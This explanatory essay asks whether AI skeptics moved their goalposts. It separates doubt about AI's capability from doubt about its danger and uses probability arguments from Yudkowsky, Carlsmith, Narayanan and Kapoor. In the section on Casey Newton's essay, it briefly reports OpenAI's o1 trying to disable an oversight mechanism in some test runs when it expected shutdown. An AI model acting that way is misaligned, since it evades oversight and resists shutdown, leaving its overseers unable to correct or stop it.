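# Doubting What AI Can Do and Doubting That It Is Dangerous: Did AI Skeptics Move Their Goalposts?

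## Two kinds of doubt about AI, and what counts as moving a goalpost

An AI skeptic doubts large claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do or the harm it could bring. People who worry about AI often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, meaning that when AI passes a test the skeptics named, they ask for a harder one instead of growing worried. Suppose a skeptic tells a friend that no AI will write a working computer program from a plain description of what the program should do. A year later, one does. The friend asks whether she is worried now, and she answers that she was wrong about the programs but is not worried.

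Her prediction failed, and she admitted it. Her friend also wanted her to be afraid, but it is not obvious that she owed him that. If she had said a year earlier that she was calm because AI could not program, she would owe him at least an explanation. But she said nothing of the kind. He mistook a remark about programming for a remark about danger, which is easy to do when "skeptic" can mean someone who doubts AI's abilities or someone who doubts its dangers.

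### Doubting the ability and doubting the danger

Capability skepticism is doubt that AI can do some task, or will be able to do it soon. Risk skepticism is doubt that AI would cause a catastrophe even if it were highly capable. Risk skepticism is therefore about conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that highly capable AI exists. Someone who thinks such AI is a century away can still hold any view about that probability.

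Suppose a physicist and an economist both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. The physicist thinks highly capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The economist puts those chances at 80% and 2.5%. Multiplying either pair gives 2% (leaving aside any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause). The physicist is a capability skeptic and the economist is a risk skeptic, even though their overall estimates are the same.

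Common definitions tend to blur the distinction between doubting AI's ability and doubting its danger. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions, describes AI risk skeptics as people who find fears of catastrophe "premature or unlikely". Someone who calls the fear premature thinks dangerous AI is too far off to worry about yet. That argument relies on doubts about capability, so news about what AI can do bears on it directly. Someone who calls the fear unlikely may accept that AI will be highly capable. Scholarly surveys classify skeptics in other ways. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) groups objections under priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and a miscellaneous heading, none of which separates the two doubts. A later survey with nearly the same title, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), classifies skeptics by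 the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes from the start that they are mistaken.

If the two doubts are independent, there should be people who hold both, only the first, only the second, or neither. All four groups exist, though some people fit their group better than others.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief and a Turing Award winner, has both doubts, at least about present systems. Brown University (2026) reported that he sees large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He called fears of human extinction "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a press interview in which he voices both doubts and says he never believed that AI systems were intrinsically dangerous. LeCun does think that systems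 built on "world models", which predict what an action will lead to, could go further than LLMs, so his lack of alarm cannot rest only on the failings of language models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about risk. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he agreed with LeCun that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. He then argued that even mediocre AI is dangerous if it is unreliable, widely used and connected to everything, because the danger depends more on its access than on its intelligence. By December 2025 he had added, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), that "you can't really align them". He therefore doesn't belong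 in the grid's column of risk skeptics, although he told an interviewer, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported, that he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now". He fears catastrophe in a wider sense, including terrorism or war in which many people die, and doubts that society would be ready if AGI came tomorrow.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the clearest case of risk skepticism that does not require AI to fail at things, though they reject the label "skeptic". In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their view does not depend on AI capabilities stalling. They do have some doubts about capability. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. They still count as risk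 skeptics here because the classification depends on what their argument rests on.

The remaining view, that AI is both capable and dangerous, is usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of machines beyond human control. Casey Newton, the technology journalist who writes the newsletter Platformer, holds a more moderate version. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published there in December 2024, he argued that AI will transform human life and that the companies building it deserve criticism mainly because they might succeed.

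| | Doubts that highly capable AI would bring catastrophe | Does not share that doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that today's kind of AI will get there | Yann LeCun: language models are a dead end, and fears of extinction are wrong | Gary Marcus: language models are overrated, and already dangerous |
| Does not rest the case on that doubt | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI may advance fast, and society can still contain it | Casey Newton: AI works, is improving, and could do great harm |

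### Two camps, or nine

Newton's essay did much to blur this grid. He divided critics of AI into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". By his account, the "fake and sucks" camp believes roughly that language models predict words without understanding concepts, so they cannot become superintelligent. The camp also believes that making the models bigger brings shrinking returns, that the limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore never earn back its investment. It further concludes, though Newton said people rarely state this, that superintelligence will not arrive soon, if ever.

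Every line of that creed concerns ability, money or timing. It contains no claim about what would happen if a highly capable AI existed, so it contains no risk skepticism. The comfort that Newton called phony comes entirely from the timing argument. His own case for "real and dangerous" also needed separate evidence for each adjective, and the evidence for "real" does not depend on the evidence for "dangerous". For "real" he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the sums that technology companies were spending, and a list of uses from screening for tuberculosis to piecing together the epic of Gilgamesh. For "dangerous" he cited a reported jump in attempted cyberattacks on Amazon and OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of runs when testers had given it reason to predict a shutdown.

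The two camps include only people who doubt AI's ability and are not worried, and people who believe in its ability and are worried. They leave out people who doubt its ability but still worry, as well as people who believe in it but are not worried, and people in these groups complained. In his reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division a false dichotomy based on the mistaken belief that a stupid AI cannot be dangerous. An AI with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda, and an army can still choose targets with an AI that makes things up.

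David Karpf, another self-described skeptic, made the point more systematically in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, which distinguishes two ways for a technology to go wrong. It can work as intended, but at a scale that brings unexpected results, or institutions can build it into critical systems while it is still flawed. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire that police departments bought and used even though, by his account, its error rate never fell far enough for it to be reliable. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, likewise doubts that AGI is coming and says one of the biggest risks is believing that it is, because that belief leads people to trust brittle systems. For someone with this worry, a system passing a test might be good news, because it fails less often, but it might also be bad news,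 because people will now trust it with work it still cannot do.

Benjamin Riley, who writes on AI and education and considers himself a skeptic, responded to Newton in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* He listed nine groups of skeptics, with members' names, and warned that the list was incomplete. The groups include cognitive scientists who doubt that language models reason, researchers in linguistics and neuroscience who study how the models handle language, skeptics of AI art, skeptics of AI in schools, scholars of technology and oppression, and people who enjoy taking the tools apart to see where they break. Marcus has a category to himself. Another group is the "neo-Luddite" commentators, who think the whole enterprise is rotten and who, in Riley's view, were the only ones close to the "fake and sucks" position. Only the group he called "Skeptics of AI Doom",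 in which he put Narayanan and Kapoor, is defined by doubting catastrophe.

Riley's description of technical skeptics requires no opinion about catastrophe, which shows how broad the label is. Riley listed Willison, a programmer, among them, and in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a short post on Riley's essay, Willison (2024) thought the description sounded right.

Riley's census is much fairer to the people in it than Newton's two camps, but it does not reproduce the grid either, because it mostly sorts people by what they study. This can hide disagreements about danger between people with similar views on ability. In a footnote, Riley placed LeCun and Yoshua Bengio side by side, as eminent scientists who both see limits in current language models and both think AGI may come through further breakthroughs. Yet the interview in New Savanna recalls that LeCun's two fellow winners of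 the 2018 Turing Award, one of whom was Bengio, warned that AI could threaten the future of humanity, and that LeCun thought this absurd.

### When the meaning of intelligence shifts

The charge that skeptics move goalposts often gets confused with a similar, older complaint called the AI effect, which is that people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern in 2004, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had remarked a little earlier that people dismiss a system as mere computation as soon as they understand it. The standard example is chess, which many people considered a mark of high intelligence to master until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics then said that the machine had only searched through a great many moves.

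Some of this is surely vanity, but some of it is learning. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that playing chess at Deep Blue's level required broad intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, and the sensible response was to stop treating skill at chess as evidence of broad intelligence. People who reason this way have given up a false belief about chess and ought to say so. They haven't broken a promise about when they would be afraid of AI, because holding a view about what intelligence is doesn't involve making one.

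A condition for alarm, by contrast, is an event that a person said in advance would make her more worried about AI. Other people can use it to interpret her present calm, and they may act on it, for instance by putting off a precaution until the event occurs. If the event occurs and she quietly names another, they were wrong to rely on it, and they can no longer test whether her calm is justified. Changing her mind about the word "intelligent" has no comparable effect, because the word doesn't affect what a machine can do to a power grid.

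The two shifts can happen together when someone argues that AI is safe because it is not truly intelligent, and names some task as the mark of true intelligence. If AI does the task and the speaker changes the definition, the speaker has also changed the condition for alarm, without making any new claim about danger.

The best-known version of the complaint against Marcus is the "AI hype cycle" that the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2022, which Platformer quotes at length. In this cycle, someone shows off a new AI, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and says that these need true intelligence. A bigger model does those tasks, the critic finds slightly harder ones, and so on. Newton added that GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Marcus once used to show its predecessors' failures. Karpf conceded that, from a certain vantage point, the skeptics' record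 does read as one "well sure, but it can't do…" after another. The complaint has some force as a charge about capability. But Alexander's cycle describes the AI effect and doesn't mention danger, so by itself it doesn't show whether Marcus or anyone else went back on a condition for alarm.

### A test in four parts

To say that someone moved the goalposts about the danger of AI is to say that all of the following are true.

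1. The person stated a condition in advance, clearly enough that others could check it.
2. The person tied the condition to danger, and not only to skill.
3. AI met the condition.
4. The person then replaced it with a harder one, without acknowledging the change.

The demand for clarity excludes many statements, such as "when AI really understands", because no one could agree on when that happened. A usable statement names a level of performance that AI can be seen to reach or not, or an equally definite event. Such statements are scarce. People seldom state their conditions carefully in interviews, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops the case against existential risk systematically, so it took its three arguments from the popular media.

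The skeptic in the invented exchange named a threshold and AI reached it, but she had never said that reaching it would be a reason to be afraid. A skeptic can also tie a threshold to danger implicitly. Someone who says that worry is premature because AI cannot yet do a certain thing has made that thing a condition for worry, whether or not she meant to. Once AI does it, she needs to find a new reason for calm or become less calm.

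People often disagree about whether AI has met a condition. When Newton raised GPT-4 with him, Marcus replied that a model may have learned the published examples and still fail on slight variations. He said he had been pointing to kinds of error, and that those kinds remained. His answer is legitimate if his original claim was about kinds of error, but evasive if it was about the examples, so judging it requires checking how he worded the claim at the time.

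The last part leaves room for changing one's mind. A skeptic may admit that an achievement she once thought would be alarming has happened, and explain why she now thinks it was a poor sign. Her reason may be bad, and critics can attack it, but she has not hidden the change. *AI Risk Skepticism* separates politicized skepticism from skepticism that seeks the truth, but the test does not depend on motive, since a sincere skeptic can move a goalpost without noticing and a paid one may not move it at all.

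Someone who has never said what would worry her cannot fail this test, however many achievements she dismisses. Her position is still weak, because if no event could worry her, her calm is not a response to evidence. But that is a different fault from moving a goalpost. The people most open to the charge of moving goalposts are those who did the more useful thing and wrote down their conditions, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni did when he published a list of warning signs.

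## The argument that a passed test obliges a skeptic to worry more

The skeptic whose friend showed her a program-writing AI had never said that such an AI would frighten her, so she broke no promise by staying calm. Her friend may still have a case for saying that she ought to be more worried than she was a year ago. She presumably had reasons for her calm, and if one of them was that AI couldn't do this sort of thing, she has lost that reason. This charge is harder to answer than the accusation of moving goalposts, because it applies even if she never said what would worry her.

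### Waiting for a sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case against waiting for a sign that AGI is near before worrying about it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he addressed people who said that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet. They were, in effect, proposing to wait for an event that would show AGI was coming, without saying which one. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers found that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who preferred to wait should at least have a schedule of what to do and when, and that without one they were just procrastinating.

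The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it frees people to act because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought nothing short of AGI itself would work like this, since the smoke was "always going to be arguable". Grace (2021), in a reply to the essay, took him to mean that no development would make fear of AGI socially acceptable instead of embarrassing.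 She objected that people came to take climate change and the ozone hole seriously without any single moment of that kind.

Yudkowsky spent much of the essay arguing that experts are poor judges of how far away an advance is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky granted that other people who said "decades" were right. But his point holds even so. Such an estimate usually comes from the thought "I don't see how to do it", which an expert can have fifty years before the event or two. AI tools also keep improving, so he roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

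He once tested this sense of distance on a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense, and AI then scored 50 to 60% on them. Within months a breakthrough had raised the score, but not to 80%, so the prediction still stood when he wrote. He put more weight on the silence, because it showed that people who were sure about the coming decades had very little to say about the next two years.

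He found the same looseness in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked about automating every occupation gave even odds of it happening within 121 years, while those asked a nearly equivalent question about every task said 44 years. Readers of the essay suggested a more mundane reason for the gap. The first group had just given dates for a series of increasingly hard jobs, and may have wanted each date to be later than the last.

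Yudkowsky expected people to move the goalposts when signs did come. He thought someone who puts off the problem until AI is better understood would, after a year of progress, want to put it off until it is better understood still. He had seen this among donors to his own institute. People who gave one year tended to give the next, and people who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" when that year arrived. He imagined skeptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could yet write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation.

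This is a persuasive account of how a goalpost can move without anyone deciding to move it, but it is nearly all about how close AGI is. The comparison with aliens assumes that their arrival would be worth dreading, or at least preparing for, which is what a risk skeptic doubts about AGI.

### When "decades away" stops being true

The timing argument, that worry is premature because dangerous AI is far off, was bound to weaken over time. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) argued that it has lost most of its force. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. Then, people with short timelines wanted to start preparing, while people with long timelines replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI within about thirty years and that bias,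 surveillance and poor working conditions deserved the attention instead. Toner thinks this was a sensible debate. By 2025, though, forecasts from industry leaders and traditional skeptics ranged from about three years to about twenty, and it had become hard to dismiss human-level AI as science fiction.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which takes up her point, cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Some capability skeptics expect it to take much longer, and the argument does not apply to them until they change their minds.

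The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supports the same argument with a failed forecast. Its page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record on short-range questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, and people who collect misses tend to leave out the hits. Still, anyone who relied on forecasts of slow progress has reason to rely on them less.

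A timing argument can also expire even if the forecast behind it was sound. If someone said in 2015 that nobody needed to worry for thirty years, more than a third of that time has now gone by, whether or not AI has passed any test. If she also thought that preparation should begin fifteen years ahead, then by her own reasoning it should begin in 2030.

Toner concluded that governments and researchers should invest in preparation immediately. This follows for anyone who always thought AGI would be worth preparing for once it came near, but not for someone who would have been calm about AGI however near it was. Such a skeptic may have argued in public that AGI was far off because that was the quickest reply. If so, she should now explain why its being near doesn't worry her.

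### What a lost reason leaves behind

Suppose a skeptic has said "AI isn't capable, so it isn't dangerous", and AI then becomes capable. A critic who concludes that AI is therefore dangerous commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. He takes the skeptic's assumption, "if AI is not capable, then it is not dangerous", and infers that because the first half (the antecedent) is now false, the second half is false too. By the same reasoning, because a car with an empty tank won't crash on the motorway, a car with a full one will. The critic needs capability to be sufficient for danger, but the skeptic's remark only made it necessary.

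Although the critic was wrong to claim a proof, he was right that something has changed. A full tank doesn't make a crash certain, but it makes one more likely than when the tank might have been empty. Likewise, if incapable AI can't be dangerous, learning that AI is capable must raise her probability of danger, unless she had already put it at zero or had always been certain that AI would be capable.

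Probability theory makes this exact. Let D be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) by some date, and let T be the event that AI passes a given test. Write P(D|T) for the probability of D given that T happens. Since AI either passes the test or doesn't,

P(D) = P(T) × P(D|T) + P(not T) × P(D|not T).

A person's estimate of the danger before a test is the average of the two estimates she would hold after a pass or a failure, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. An average lies between the two numbers, so if a failure would lower her estimate, a pass must raise it.

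Yudkowsky derived this rule in an earlier essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and illustrated it with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained in 1631 that courts treated a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt and a good life as proof too, because witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. Yudkowsky's objection was that "you can't have it both ways". A skeptic who finds every AI failure reassuring and every success irrelevant makes the same mistake in the other direction, because no result can make her worry more.

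How much she owes depends on her numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its report on skeptical and worried forecasters, gives an example in which a skeptic starts with P(D) = 1%, gives the test a 20% chance of being met, and would fall to 0.41% if it weren't. Then

1% = 0.20 × P(D|T) + 0.80 × 0.41%.

The last term comes to 0.328%, which leaves 0.672% for the first. Dividing that by 0.20 gives P(D|T) = 3.36%. (The report prints 3.37% because it rounded the other figures.) Once she has settled on the other three probabilities, she has to more than triple her estimate if AI passes.

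Failure would lower her estimate by 0.59 of a percentage point and success would raise it by 2.36, four times as much, because she thought failure four times as likely. In general, the rise equals the fall multiplied by P(not T)/P(T). A capability skeptic is confident that AI will fail, so each failure should reassure her only slightly, and a success should worry her much more. For a given fall after a failure, the more confident she was that AI would fail, the more a success should raise her estimate.

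That proviso limits the charge. If AI's failure would not have made the skeptic worry less, its success does not oblige her to worry more. Someone who lists chatbots' mistakes to show that a company's advertising is false has taken no comfort about catastrophe from them. The argument applies to people whom the failures did reassure, including those who never said so.

### Fear that one can see coming

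A rational person can sometimes predict which way her estimate will move, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in an essay on predictable changes of mind about AI risk. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. She can't adopt that extra confidence in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will show she was wrong. Only the average of her possible later estimates has to equal her present one. The skeptic in the last example should likewise be 80% confident of ending up a little calmer.

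Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was writing about a different group, people who expect AI to improve a great deal and are calm now, but who get a fright each time it improves as expected. He imagines someone who gives GPT-6 an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and who would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today ought to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if anyone asks her today, before she has seen a frightening model, she may well say 10%. This mistake can cost her money if she bets. She thinks she would put doom at only 20% even after a scary smart GPT-6, so she agrees that, if one arrives, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. When it does arrive, she finds that she now believes 50%, and she has to sell the ticket for $20 less than she thinks it is worth.

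He had made the mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. He soon realized that he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would justify if he were facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

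A simple rule lets skeptics check themselves for the same error. Nobody should think it more than 1/x likely that her estimate will one day be x times as high. The reason is the same average as before: if there were a 60% chance of doubling, that possibility alone would contribute 1.2 times the present estimate. So a person at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will reach 10%. The rule bites hardest on very small numbers. Carlsmith applies it to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that number must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would take her to 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called even this number too generous to the worriers, and doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all.)

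The rule also applies to skeptics who are waiting for something other than a feat by AI. Suppose someone won't take the argument for catastrophe seriously until it appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper within a given period, and would then put the chance of catastrophe above 1%, she should already put it above 0.1%.

A person who was reassured when AI failed has to be less reassured when it succeeds, even if she has no numbers at all. Few people carry such numbers in their heads, and one can object that it's unfair to hold them to figures they produced only because somebody insisted. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this objection. He imagines a person badgered into giving the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40, and hears that her estimate has just risen more than a billionfold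 for no reason, though her underlying view is sound. The objection works against anyone who reads too much into a skeptic's exact figures, but it doesn't change the direction in which her estimate should move.

### Two and a half times almost nothing

A skeptic who should worry more after an AI passes a test can still have very little reason to worry. The result mostly bears on the chance that powerful AI is coming, rather than on how dangerous it would be if it came. If the skeptic thinks that danger is very small, the overall risk stays very small even when powerful AI becomes more likely.

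Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that powerful AI is near, and AI then passes a test that it is three times likelier to pass if powerful AI is near than if it isn't. The odds were 1 to 9, and multiplying by three makes them 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Suppose also that this person sees a 10% risk of catastrophe if powerful AI is near and, for simplicity, no risk otherwise. Before the test the danger was 10% of 10%, or 1%, and after it the danger is 10% of 25%, or 2.5%. The chance of the worst event in history has risen by one and a half percentage points, and one would expect that to show in how the person talks and votes.

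Someone with a conditional risk of 0.13% who hears the same news raises her estimate of the danger from 0.013% to 0.033%. That is the same ratio, two and a half times, but an absolute increase of only about one in 5,000. If a friend asked whether she was more worried, "yes" would be accurate, but "barely" would give him a better idea of her state of mind.

A conditional risk of 0.13% is close to what real skeptics' forecasts imply. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's report gave a median of 0.12% for catastrophe by 2100 and 90% for powerful AI by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.13%, though this is rough because no single forecaster need have held both medians. Since these skeptics already expected powerful AI by 2100, becoming certain of it would raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.12% to 0.13%, as long as their conditional risk stayed the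 same. More generally, if someone treats a new AI capability only as evidence that powerful AI is coming, it cannot raise their estimate above their conditional risk.

Carlsmith gives a more everyday example, which he got from Katja Grace. You are in a boat going down a river. You think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, 10% likely that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. You pass the place and see no sign. Your chance of dying is now 10%. You were right to expect this rise, and you will still probably live. But if you jumped to 50% on seeing no sign, your earlier beliefs couldn't explain it. Either you had noticed something about the waterfall itself, or you had never really believed your 10%. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely and probably harmless is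 in the same position, and should expect to grow somewhat more worried as AI improves.

"Tiny" may be the wrong word when the stakes are this large. A one-in-5,000 chance of losing eight billion people comes to 1.6 million deaths on average, and governments spend heavily to prevent far fewer. A risk skeptic could accept this and support some precautions without feeling any dread, but she can't treat the smallness of the change as proof that there was none. Her critic can't work out the amount of the change from the ratio alone. Much of their disagreement over how she should react to a passed test is about her conditional risk, and the test may have provided little evidence about that.

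Evidence of what AI can do sometimes affects the conditional risk too. If powerful AI comes sooner than expected, people will have had less time to learn how to control it. A skeptic who was calm because she expected decades of preparation should then raise both numbers. The 2.5% in the example doesn't include this effect, so it is too low for that skeptic.

### When the other number falls

A skeptic can accept all of this arithmetic and still end up no more worried than before if she lowers her conditional risk when the test raises the chance that powerful AI is near. In the example that started at 10% and 10%, the test raises that chance to 25%, so she has to lower the conditional risk to 4% to keep the total at 1%. If AI passes more tests of the same strength, and each adds new evidence, she has to lower it again each time.

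| Tests passed | Chance that powerful AI is near | Danger if conditional risk stays at 10% | Conditional risk needed to hold the danger at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Two | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Three | 75% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Four | 90% | 9% | 1.1% |

The last column is consistent with probability theory, since people can learn about a machine's dangers as well as its powers, and may learn both from the same demonstration. But the fall from 10% to 4% needs evidence of its own, which must be roughly 2.7 times more likely if powerful AI would be harmless than if it would be catastrophic. By the fourth test, the accumulated evidence must be about ten times more likely on the same comparison, and the skeptic should be able to say what that evidence was.

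A skeptic can legitimately lower the conditional risk if she learns something about control from how AI passes the test. Suppose that she and her friend had both expected any machine as good at programming as the program-writing AI to pursue its own aims and resist people who interrupted it. Instead, the machine writes excellent programs, stops whenever anyone tells it to, and leaves a trail of work that a much weaker program can check. It might have behaved otherwise, and then they should have become more afraid. How far they should lower the conditional risk depends on how good a guide this machine is to more powerful ones.

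Yudkowsky, the most prominent critic of waiting for signs, conceded that how AI succeeds at a task can change what people should learn from the success, although he was writing about how near AGI is, not about control. He noted that the impressive tasks AI manages first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He counted Deep Blue's win at chess as an example, but he drew the opposite conclusion about the victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because it used fairly general learning techniques. So the complaint that a test turned out to be easy is sometimes true.

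In the identity, P(D|T) is an average over all the ways AI might pass, so a skeptic who uses this defense is also committed to a view about the other ways. In the first worked example, P(D|T) was 3.36%. Suppose she thought that, if AI passed, there was a 60% chance it would do so by some narrow trick, which would leave her probability of D at 1%. Then her probability of D must have averaged 6.9% across the other ways of passing, because 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6.9% = 3.36%. If AI does use the trick, she can consistently stay at 1%, but only if some other way of passing would have alarmed her much more than the bare result did. If she can't describe one, she would have said "it was only a trick" about any success.

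She may also have to give up some earlier reassurance. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that nobody can weaken the evidence from one result of a test without weakening the evidence from the other. Suppose AI failed the test last year, and she lowered her estimate of the danger from 1% to 0.41% as a result. This year it passes, and she decides that the test never had anything to do with danger. Then last year's failure was not evidence of safety either, and she should return to 1%. Even dismissing the test should therefore more than double her estimate.

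Many of the reasons people give for a lower conditional risk were available before the test, such as that companies may fix problems as they appear, or that society has always adapted to new machines. These may be excellent reasons, but someone who already held them had counted them when she arrived at 10%, and she can't count them again just because AI has learned to program. If she hadn't thought of them, or had given them too little weight, her old number was a mistake, and Carlsmith would encourage her to say so. He thinks people should say "oops" and move to the right view as fast as they can, even when the size of the move makes their former selves look foolish. But errors of judgment can run in either direction. If she discovers after each success that her conditional risk had been too high, and by about the amount that keeps the total where it was, she is more likely to be protecting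 the total than correcting a mistake.

The skeptic might reply that she has looked at the new machine and it doesn't frighten her. Carlsmith gives this some weight. Although a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash when she panics on board, he generally trusts his later self over his earlier one because the later self has seen more, and he thinks this must also hold when the later self is calmer. But he suspects that people also grow calm for worse reasons. They had imagined the frightening machine in some strange future, so when it arrives and their daily lives are the same as before, they conclude that it can't be the machine they had in mind.

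An outsider cannot easily tell these cases apart, because they differ in how the skeptic would have reacted to a result that never occurred. Spee could see that the trials were rigged because he had heard many confessions, from women of good and bad reputation alike, and had watched each kind of evidence lead to the same verdict. A critic who has seen one skeptic respond to one success cannot make that comparison unless she wrote down beforehand what she would conclude from each result, including what the AI would have to do, in passing the test, to frighten her.

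## The argument that tests of skill were never conditions for alarm

Before AI passed the tests that people now cite against them, some skeptics had explained why a passed test would not alarm them. If a skeptic published her reason in 2019, she can't have invented it as an excuse in 2025, though it may still be a bad reason. When a skeptic first gives a reason the day after AI passes a test, even a good one, her critics have only her word that it was why she hadn't been alarmed.

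Some of these skeptics think AI can become extremely capable without becoming dangerous. Others think AI is already dangerous because people depend on it even though it is unreliable. Neither view implies that the danger starts when AI passes an exam.

### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case that capable AI need not be dangerous in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, and their newsletter later took its name. "Normal" is a confusing word here, because they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually and with people in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute what follows from that growth.

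People who fear a loss of control usually reason that ever more capable AI will gain ever more power, and that AI with enough power will escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as solving specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people who fear superintelligence have more or less given up on keeping power from capable AI and rely instead on alignment, the attempt to make sure that even a very powerful AI doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining that power in the first place.

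Their May 2025 follow-up, AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, applies this distinction to a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei lists feats such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, then adds activities such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. The feats show what the system can do, but the activities depend on people's permission. An AI might identify exactly which drug to test next, but it can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it experiment on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't.

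They conclude that AI doesn't become dangerous at any particular level of capability, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for safety. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious nor sudden, unlike the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. They imagine a much better version of o3, a model that OpenAI had just released. This imagined model plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, and it meets some definitions of AGI. But it still can't learn a new skill from experience, and it probably fails badly at many ordinary jobs.

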